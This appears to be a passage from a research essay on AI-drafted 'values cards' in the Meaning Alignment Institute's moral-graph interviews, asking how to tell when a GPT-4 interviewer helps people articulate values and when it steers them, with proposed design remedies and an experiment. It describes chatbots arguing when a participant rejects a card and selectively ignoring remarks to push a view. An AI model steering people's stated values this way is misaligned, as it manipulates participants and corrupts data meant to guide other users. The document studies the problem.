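- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Suppose two bets are each worth 9 chips on average, but the first offers better odds and the second a larger prize. Many people choose the first bet but ask a higher price for the second when they imagine selling it. One explanation is that people focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when naming a price. If they had a settled ranking of the two bets, both methods should reveal it. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes the view that emerged from such reversals, which is that people often construct their preferences while researchers are eliciting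 them.

Many questions about values have no measure as obvious as money is for comparing two bets. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discuss surveys that put a monetary value on things like the protection of wetlands. Few people have thought about what a wetland is worth to them. Gregory and colleagues argue that researchers should work like architects, helping people build a value they can defend, rather than like archaeologists, trying to uncover one that already exists.

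In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein call values *labile* if they shift easily with the way someone asks about them. They warn that when people don't know what they want, an interviewer can cause three kinds of error, and "the method becomes the message". Confusing questions make answers vary at random, and hints about the "correct" answer push them in one direction. An interviewer can also make people's judgments too extreme by suggesting that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are.

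Values cards seem especially likely to cause the last kind of error. A participant may have mixed feelings about discipline that she has never sorted out, but she receives a tidy card with no place to record that she was sure of one line and guessing about another.

In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Fischhoff described two assumptions at opposite ends of a range, under which interviewers have different duties. At one end, researchers assume that people have ready answers to almost any question about their values. At the other, they assume that people have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for an unfamiliar question.

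| | If people have ready answers | If people construct answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the interviewer should do | Ask clearly and otherwise stay out of the way | Help the person think, and offer more than one way of looking at the question |
| What can go wrong | Recording a guess as a settled view | Replacing the person's view with the interviewer's |
| What it may mean if a different wording gets a different answer | One of the questions was badly worded | The person is still working out what she thinks |

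There are limits to what people can reasonably say when they construct an answer. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people build specific preferences from more basic values. Most people have to work out 17 times 24, and they can get it wrong. Basic values, unlike a multiplication problem, may support several answers. Ruth's concern for reliability and her affection for children could reasonably lead to a card about finishing what you start or one about being someone others can depend on, but not to one about winning at any cost.

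Fischhoff expected people to have ready answers about matters that are familiar, affect them personally and come up often in public debate. Many people have such answers about abortion, but probably not about what they attend to when they make a difficult choice. An MGE interview may therefore start with an answer the participant already had and end with one that she and the model constructed together. The interviewer then has to help her without replacing her view with its own, and the "Religious Adherence" conversation shows how hard that is. The chatbot offered its participant one interpretation at a time, then one card, and defended the card when she objected.

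Every method has this difficulty. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein think there may be no substitute for an interactive interview in which the interviewer admits to helping people create the values they express. They also warn that even great care may not resolve deep inconsistencies in what someone wants. If it doesn't, an honest record would have to include them.

### The case for helping people find the words

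Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that the participant's own first words are no freer of outside influence than the card. They note that some people defer to a slogan they picked up on an issue they haven't thought much about, while others adopt an ideology because of peer pressure or because they like sharing a cause with others. The woman who writes "abortion is murder" also got those words from somewhere, so leaving her slogan alone does not remove outside influence.

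This is a strong reply to anyone who treats unassisted answers as the true ones, but a slogan and a card can have different origins. A person may have argued about a slogan for years with people who hate it, or joined the movement that uses it and stayed because she agreed. She did not choose the model that drafted her card, and she reads its wording without hearing from anyone who would put things differently. The model may also give other participants the same wording, whereas their slogans came from rival movements.

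Recording only first answers would also cut off the moral learning that MGE is meant to encourage. The researchers argue that averaging what everyone now thinks would do the same. They compare MGE with *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Klingefjord and colleagues think that approach treats people as black boxes and leaves the AI to guess. In MGE, the person does some of the learning herself and can object if the result looks wrong.

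Yet they also describe the moral graph as "a snapshot of what humans care about". If the interviews taught participants something, the graph shows what participants cared about after talking to GPT-4, not what Americans thought beforehand.

Participants' reports suggest that they learned something. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's survey, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. One wrote, "I was encouraged to reflect upon my own values, a most rewarding experience." In the later paper, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. There is no reason to think they were insincere.

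But someone the chatbot had persuaded would probably say the same. Before the interview she had several half-formed thoughts about discipline, and afterwards she has one well-worded view. That change would feel like clarity whether she had held the view all along, reached it by noticing something she had missed, or been pushed towards it by the model. It would also feel like clarity if the interview had made her opinions seem more coherent than they were.

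A person's statement that the interview clarified their thinking can be weak evidence that it helped rather than steered them. Suppose 75% of people whom the interview had helped would say this, and so would 60% of those it had steered. Someone who at first thought help and steering equally likely should then put the chance of help at 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 56%. These percentages are invented, and the statement would be stronger evidence if people who had been steered usually felt confused. The experiments on false memories and choice blindness suggest that they often don't.

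The Institute found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they had come away with a better idea of what was important to them. Perhaps they gained more from the conversation. But if GPT-4 leaned away from tradition and duty, as some other models seem to, the interview may also have changed Republicans' answers more, and they may have felt that change as clarification. A comparison with people who spent 15 minutes writing about their values alone would at least show whether the chatbot contributed to the feeling. The Institute cautions that participants judged only the process and never used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some of them dislike.

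### Would the person mind how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman asks what makes a value a person's own. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he accepts that everyone's values have outside causes. He argues that a value is not a person's own just because it fits with everything else she wants, since a skilled manipulator could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires. It is also not enough, he says, that nobody stopped her from doing what she wanted, because hypnosis changes what people want without stopping them from acting. A chatbot that steers a conversation likewise leaves the participant free to type whatever she likes.

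Christman therefore looks at how the person came to have the desire. According to Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, the 1991 version of his account has three conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she did not resist.
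- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman revised the account in his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. *Autonomous by Default* (Quante, 2013) explains that, in the newer version, a value counts as a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically, under a variety of conditions, on the value and how she came to hold it. Nothing may distort that reflection. Alienation here means feeling constrained by the value and firmly wanting to repudiate it. She must also be able to act on the value and, more generally, to reflect on what motivates her.

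In the first of two invented interviews, Amir chooses the homework question and says that the boy should lose his computer. The chatbot asks how Amir himself learned to do dull work. He describes his grandmother, who sat at the kitchen table with her sewing while he did fractions. The chatbot asks whether it mattered more that she kept him company or that she kept an eye on him. He thinks about it and says company. He would never have put it that way himself, but he approves a card about making sure that a child has company when work is hard. If he later read the transcript and saw that "company" was the chatbot's word, he would not mind, because it had offered him two readings and he remembers those times well enough to know which was right.

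Nora starts with the same answer. She says twice that doing chores as a girl taught her that other people were relying on her. The chatbot ignores both remarks and asks when she has seen a child absorbed in something. It calls her answer beautiful and asks for another example. After a few more rounds, she approves a card about following a child's interests. She likes the card until she reads the transcript and sees that the chatbot never responded to what she said about the chores. She now feels that it managed her and wants to withdraw the card.

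Both of them accepted words they would not have found, but only Nora would reject the result if she learned how it was produced. Christman's condition has plausible implications in both cases. Under this condition, the fault lies in what the chatbot did with Nora's answers, so she can object to the card and still think curiosity is good.

The case is harder to judge if Nora reads the transcript and doesn't mind. She might say that the chatbot was right to get her off the subject of chores. Perhaps it did help her, or perhaps the interview also changed how she judges it. Christman saw a similar problem in an account by the philosopher Robert Young, who asks whether a person still identifies with a desire once she knows where it came from. Christman objects that conditioning could be so severe that it controls her reaction to that knowledge too. A short chat is nothing like severe conditioning,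 but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling people afterwards about a writing assistant's bias did not undo its effect on their opinions.

Christman can answer that Nora's reflection doesn't count if something distorted it. But then we have to know already whether the interview distorted it, which is what we hoped to learn from her reaction.

Quante thinks Christman's condition is too weak for another reason. It rules out only values from which a person would feel deeply alienated, and doesn't help much with the many cases between rejection and wholehearted endorsement. Most doubtful values cards probably fall there. Several participants in the study by Yun and colleagues agreed with an answer but said they would not have put it that way. They are unlikely to have wanted to repudiate the answer, so it would count as their own on Christman's test. Christman also wrote the newer conditions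 for a person's basic organising values, such as her religious faith, and not for a line about role models on a card about homework.

A stricter test would also have drawbacks. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman warns that some accounts of autonomy require more self-understanding than most people ever achieve. If a participant's approval counted only after she had traced every phrase to its source, researchers would overrule nearly everyone. Quante proposes that we treat people as autonomous by default and look more closely when there is a specific reason for doubt. In value interviews, this would mean that Amir's approval stands, while the two ignored remarks about chores are reason enough to go back to Nora.

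A review of *The Politics of Persons* objects that a test based on hypothetical reflection lets other people decide whether someone's values are her own. For example, a developer could claim that participants would not have minded how the model wrote their cards if they had seen it. The developer may be right, but participants have the better claim to decide, and they can be shown the transcript and asked.

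### How can we tell help from steering?

A card that helps someone should make a claim that her own experience could show to be wrong. If Amir had remembered his grandmother leaving the room as soon as he opened his books, "company" would have been the wrong word. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card described no experience that either supported or contradicted "feelings of loyalty and blessing". Since an interview can also influence what people remember, the best evidence comes from outside it, for example from Amir's sister, who might remember the kitchen differently.

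The person also needs to be free to refuse. A "no" button gives her little freedom if the chatbot argues when she presses it, as it did in that conversation. This is the easiest kind of steering to find because auditors can look for it in the transcripts.

The result also shouldn't depend on the model's leanings. An interviewer with different habits should have helped the person reach much the same view. Amir can't check this from his own transcript, however carefully he reads it. If the chatbot suggests "company" to everyone who mentions a grandparent, it may still have helped Amir, whose card fits him, but researchers could find that pattern only by comparing many interviews.

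These criteria would settle many cases, but they conflict when steering ends well. Suppose ten years later Nora is glad the chatbot ignored the chores, because she came to know her son far better by following his interests. A defender of MGE could call this an epistemic gain if Nora can say what her old view missed. On the constructive view, despite her good luck, the chatbot failed in its duty because it gave her only one way of looking at the question. For Christman, the answer depends on whether she would still want to repudiate the value after reflecting properly on how she got it, and after ten years she might not.

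Nora can reasonably forgive the chatbot if the card affects only how she raises her own child. But other parents may ask for advice from a model trained on her card. They would never learn that she had talked about chores, so her gladness is no reason for them to accept an interview that ignored what she said.

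## Which interview designs reduce the effect, and at what cost?

Warning Nora that her interviewer might be biased would probably have helped little, since warnings failed in the co-writing experiments. Designers can instead change what a participant does during the interview and what the model does with her answers. Most evidence on such changes comes from people who were checking an AI's advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of overreliance on AI mainly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers, which a value interview does not have.

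### Writing first

A participant could write a short statement of what she would pay attention to and why before the chatbot asks anything, and the researchers could keep it beside the card. She would then form her own thoughts before seeing the model's, and anyone could see how far the card had moved from her statement. Bhat and colleagues found that people in their sessions often began reading suggestions before they had finished thinking. They recommend that an assistant complete sentences only once the writer's direction is clear, and that it place to the side any ideas that could change the topic or the writer's stance.

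Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They studied *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its answer. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. They got advice from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it, depending on the design. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% of the time for people using the other three designs.

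Those three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a pause. None of them eliminated the harm from wrong advice. On questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs and 8% when the advice appeared immediately.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested a write-first design on a task closer to an interview. They asked 60 people to think of reasons supporting a health claim, such as that urine does not help a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas alone first. The study measured how much vocabulary people's ideas shared with the model's, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The ideas of people who wrote first scored 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the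 others. People who wrote first also felt more ownership of the result, but took about two minutes longer (711 seconds compared with 575).

Some of the difference in vocabulary is automatic, because the model could not have influenced ideas people wrote down before they saw it. This would be an advantage in a value interview, since researchers would have at least one text in the participant's own words.

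Advice can still sway people who have already given their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then with AI advice, and on average moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's. They moved whether or not the advice was better than their first estimate. Confidence may reduce this effect. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). An interviewer could therefore ask Ruth how sure she is of each sentence she writes, and researchers could check most carefully the lines of her card that cover what she was unsure about.

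The main drawback of writing first is that people left alone often write slogans, though a better question can help. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of values in Sri Lanka, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important but endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a situation. The researchers concluded that people had not recognised the term, but the situation might also have made the idea more attractive, which would itself be a suggestion effect. An open question about the participant's own life avoids both problems: "Think of the last time you had to get a child to do something dull. What did you pay attention to?"

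Writing her own statement first could also lead a participant to defend it out of consistency. She would then be less swayed by the model's suggestions, but she would also learn less from the interview.

### Listening without adding

Counsellors trained in *motivational interviewing*, a method developed by the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, learn not to decide for clients what they mean. They help people who are unsure about changing a habit, such as heavy drinking, find their own reasons to change. They rely heavily on *reflective listening*, in which the counsellor briefly states what the client seems to mean and lets the client correct it.

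A simple reflection stays close to the client's words, while a complex one adds a guess about what the client meant. When Ruth says that her father never finished anything and that they all paid for it, a simple reflection would be "You all paid for it." The chatbot's reflection, that responsibility to her family matters to her, is complex. A drafting model could use simple reflections for most of the interview, and when it does guess, say so and offer an alternative. Amir's interviewer did this when it asked whether his grandmother's company or her watchful eye had mattered more.

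In motivational interviewing, however, counsellors deliberately pick out and reflect the remarks that favour change, because they want the client to drink less. Nora's chatbot did something similar when it followed up every mention of absorbed children and dropped the chores. A drafting model should therefore listen in the same way but without this selection. It could restate every reason the person has given, including those that don't fit the emerging card, and then ask "What have I left out?", which can't be answered with a reflexive yes.

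Research on conversation supports this rule, because it shows how strongly people favour confirming a summary. But the rule also makes the interview duller and less helpful to people who can't find the words. Ruth, for example, may need someone to guess before she can say what her father's habits have to do with the homework.

### Showing where each line came from

A draft could print the participant's own words beside each line and mark anything the model added. A person who has lost track of where an idea came from would see its source, and a tired person would have less searching to do. On the "Religious Adherence" card, "loyalty" and "blessing" would have been marked as the model's additions.

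The software has to trace each word back to whoever used it first. Software that stopped at the nearest matching quotation would have credited the woman with "aligned", which the chatbot had introduced. If the software replaces her draft with a card from someone else's interview, it should show her both the draft and the card.

*AnchoredAI* (2025) found that attaching an AI's comments to specific passages improved writers' agency and ownership. But a person can feel that a text is hers and still miss a mistake in it. A quotation can also make a bad inference look well supported. Yun and colleagues' interview participants noticed when the model read too much into a joke, but they might have missed a weak inference from a serious remark.

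Reading order matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading each product's description, people saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after some of the reviews themselves. The summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes swayed them more.

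By analogy, a participant should reread her own answers before she sees the card. Because she wrote them herself, they may do more to steady her judgment than strangers' reviews would. Rereading takes only a minute or two.

Traceable drafts have a larger drawback for the moral graph, because the more closely a card keeps to one person's words, the fewer people can share it. A traced version of the woman's card would mention Jesus and the Bible, and a Muslim with a similar attachment to scripture would need a different card. Klingefjord and colleagues could keep the general card for comparison and store the specific one beneath it, so that anyone auditing the graph could see what the general card leaves out.

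### Offering more than one draft

A single polished text can seem like the default, so Bhat and colleagues suggest offering alternatives and showing how each would change the surrounding text. A model could draft two cards from Ruth's answers, one about finishing what you start and the other about being someone others can rely on. If she picks the second and crosses out a line, she tells the researchers more than if she had seen only one card and approved it.

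The closest experimental result is discouraging. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw an explanation of why an AI's suggestion was better than another option followed bad suggestions about as often as people who saw an explanation of the suggestion alone. Making their own choice first did not help them either. The researchers suspect that the explanation was more persuasive because it gave evidence directly against the choice a person had just made. They also think that people faced with two poor options settled for the better one.

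Two drafts without an argument might work better, since nobody would be telling Ruth that her own statement is inferior. But she could still settle for the better of two drafts that both miss her point. Three drafts by the same model may also have similar themes and wording. If all three are about autonomy, she has seen more of the model's wording than she would have with one draft, and choosing among them may make her feel more certain that the result is hers. The options should therefore include her own first statement, with only the spelling corrected, and "none of these".

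### Replacing the yes

MGE's approval question combines two questions. In the printed conversation, the chatbot asked whether the card reflected what the woman valued and whether it reflected what she would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. She might have said yes to the first and no to the second, because the card described her own faith well enough but would also apply to Buddhists. Asking them separately would have added a few seconds.

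A choice between statements deals with acquiescence more directly, because a person who agrees with everything can't agree with two rival cards at once. Suppose a participant sees her own card and one from another person's interview, in random order. Let *t* be the share of people who can tell which is theirs, and suppose the rest pick at random. Then

share choosing their own card = *t* + (1 − *t*)/2

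*t* would be 0.78 if 89% chose their own card, and 0.2 if 60% did. An approval rate is not enough to estimate *t* without a foil test.

If the order of the cards is random, someone who always picks the upper one adds noise to this measure but no bias. The rival card has to cover the same subject, or people will recognise their own by its topic, such as homework. A choice shows only which card fits better, so Ruth also needs a way to say that she holds both values or neither.

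Asking for reasons can also help. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), university students each wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed, such as one containing a made-up theory with made-up references. The table compares 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion with 64 who also had to write a reason each time.

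| What students had to do | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each suggestion | 65% | 81% | 31% |
| Accept or reject each one and give a reason | 41% | 86% | 16% |

All these students wrote their own proposal first, although nearly half used some AI to do it, and all saw a notice that AI can make mistakes. Even so, the first group accepted most of the flawed suggestions. Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help either. In a third group, which could accept everything at once, 32% did so. People may therefore approve a card with a tick box beside every line as carelessly as a card with one button.

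Students often gave thin reasons, such as "it's reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice", or repeated the benefits that the suggestion had promised. Tao and colleagues can show that the requirement worked but not how. It also raised the median time from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything. A values card has about half as many lines as there were suggestions, so the requirement might add a minute and a half to an interview.

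This result seems compatible with the choice-blindness experiments, in which explaining a swapped answer made people more attached to it. Those people were defending an answer they believed they had already given, whereas the students were still deciding and could give a reason for saying no. A value interview should likewise ask the participant, before she has approved anything, whether she would keep or strike each line and why. Even then, she can't look up whether she attends to feelings of loyalty, as a student can with whether a reference exists.

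The wording of the challenge also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts on people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts. People missed errors least often in the "Assumptions" group and most often in the "WhatIf" group. The difference was modest, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. This result slightly supports asking "What does this card assume about you that you never told me?" rather than "What if the card were about something else?"

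A question that presupposes a fault, such as "What is wrong with this draft?", leads people to object rather than agree. Some people will invent an objection to be helpful, so researchers should also count how often people reject lines that fit their values.

A participant's objections should be kept on her card. The woman's condition, "only with fellow Christians", could have become the context in which her value applied, and people voting on the card would then have seen it. This adds no work for participants, but it does for the people who build the graph, because two cards with the same text and different conditions would count as different values.

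### Varying the interviewer

Researchers can test for a bias that affects every interview by randomly assigning people to different models and instructions, then checking whether people favor the same values. One prompt might tell the model to ask about duties first, and another to ask about personal experiences. If people favor curiosity over discipline under every version, the result is less likely to come from one model's bias. If the preference changes, developers should not train a model on either answer.

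Splitting the sample makes the estimate for each version less precise. With 500 people and five versions, each version interviews 100 people, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Only a large difference between versions would be detectable. The method also misses any lean that the models share, and the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested seemed to share one. A few interviews by trained people would provide a comparison that doesn't depend on the models, but at a much higher price.

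### How much effort can an interview demand?

An interview with all of these features would take far longer than MGE's 15 minutes, and people dislike the kind of work it would add. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort in a wide range of tasks. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. The more people trusted the AI and liked using it, the worse they did when it was wrong. A developer who chose an interview design based on participants' satisfaction ratings could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

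Some people will also quit a longer interview, and they may differ from those who stay. Suppose that a fifth of participants quit, and that 60% of them lean towards discipline, compared with 50% of those who stay. The researchers would report 50% when the true figure was 52%. In the earlier invented example, a common push of 0.2 cut the share leaning towards discipline from 54% to 46%. With these numbers, a longer interview that removed the push would be more accurate, because it would replace an error of 8 points with one of 2. If half the participants quit and differed more sharply from the rest, the longer interview could be less accurate.

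Every interview could include the opening statement, the tracing of lines to their sources, and the record of objections. The opening statement takes a few minutes, and the model does most of the tracing. Researchers could ask only a random fifth of participants to write reasons and choose between cards, then use the results to estimate how many of the other participants' cards are wrong.

### An experiment with four groups

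The test with two leaning interviewers, one towards curiosity and one towards discipline, would show whether a lean can change people's cards. Two more groups would show how an ordinary drafting model compares. Everyone would answer the homework question, and researchers would assign them at random to one of four conditions:

- **Self-written:** people answer fixed open questions and write their own card, with an example of the format on an unrelated subject.
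- **Neutral drafter:** a model interviews them under instructions to avoid leading questions, then drafts the card.
- **Curiosity drafter:** the same model asks as many questions, but its summaries and examples lean slightly towards curiosity.
- **Discipline drafter:** its summaries and examples lean equally far towards discipline.

Studies of AI advice often measure influence by recording a person's judgment before and after the advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does for advice from several AIs. Asking people for an answer just before the interview would have them write first, which might protect them from the lean. Researchers should therefore collect this answer a few weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did.

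They would then collect three more texts from each person: the approved card, a free answer about a new case on the same day, and another some weeks later. A new case, such as a girl who wants to give up the piano, would keep people from repeating the card. Raters who don't know which group a text came from would place each one on a scale from discipline to curiosity.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d*, each group needs about

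*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

| Comparison | Assumed difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity drafter and discipline drafter | 0.4 | 100 |
| Either leaning drafter and the neutral one | 0.2 | 390 |
| Neutral drafter and self-written cards | 0.1 | 1,570 |

The assumed difference is largest in the top row because the two drafters push in opposite directions. Four groups of 390 come to 1,560 people, about three times as many as in the MGE trial. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them would cut the number needed per group from 390 to about 200. But even 390 people per group would be too few to detect a small lean in the neutral drafter, which developers would most like to know about.

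The table shows how to read a difference between the two leaning groups.

| Approved cards | Free answers that day | Free answers weeks later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | Differ | A suggestion effect that lasted |
| Differ | Differ | Same | A suggestion effect that faded, leaving a card that no longer fits |
| Differ | Same | Same | An endorsement effect: people approved cards without changing their view |
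| Same | Same | Same | No effect large enough to detect |

A difference between the neutral drafter's cards and the self-written ones would be harder to interpret. If the drafted cards are closer to curiosity, the model may have its own bias toward it, or its questions may have brought out something that people overlook when they write alone. More people may also quit the self-written group, since it has the hardest task, so the researchers should report how many people quit each group and follow up with those who did.

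Repeating the experiment with written reasons or traceable drafts would show whether those remedies shrink the gap between the two leaning groups. The lean should be mild, because telling participants about it afterwards may not undo its effect. The researchers should still tell them, and should keep the cards from both leaning groups out of any data used to train a model.
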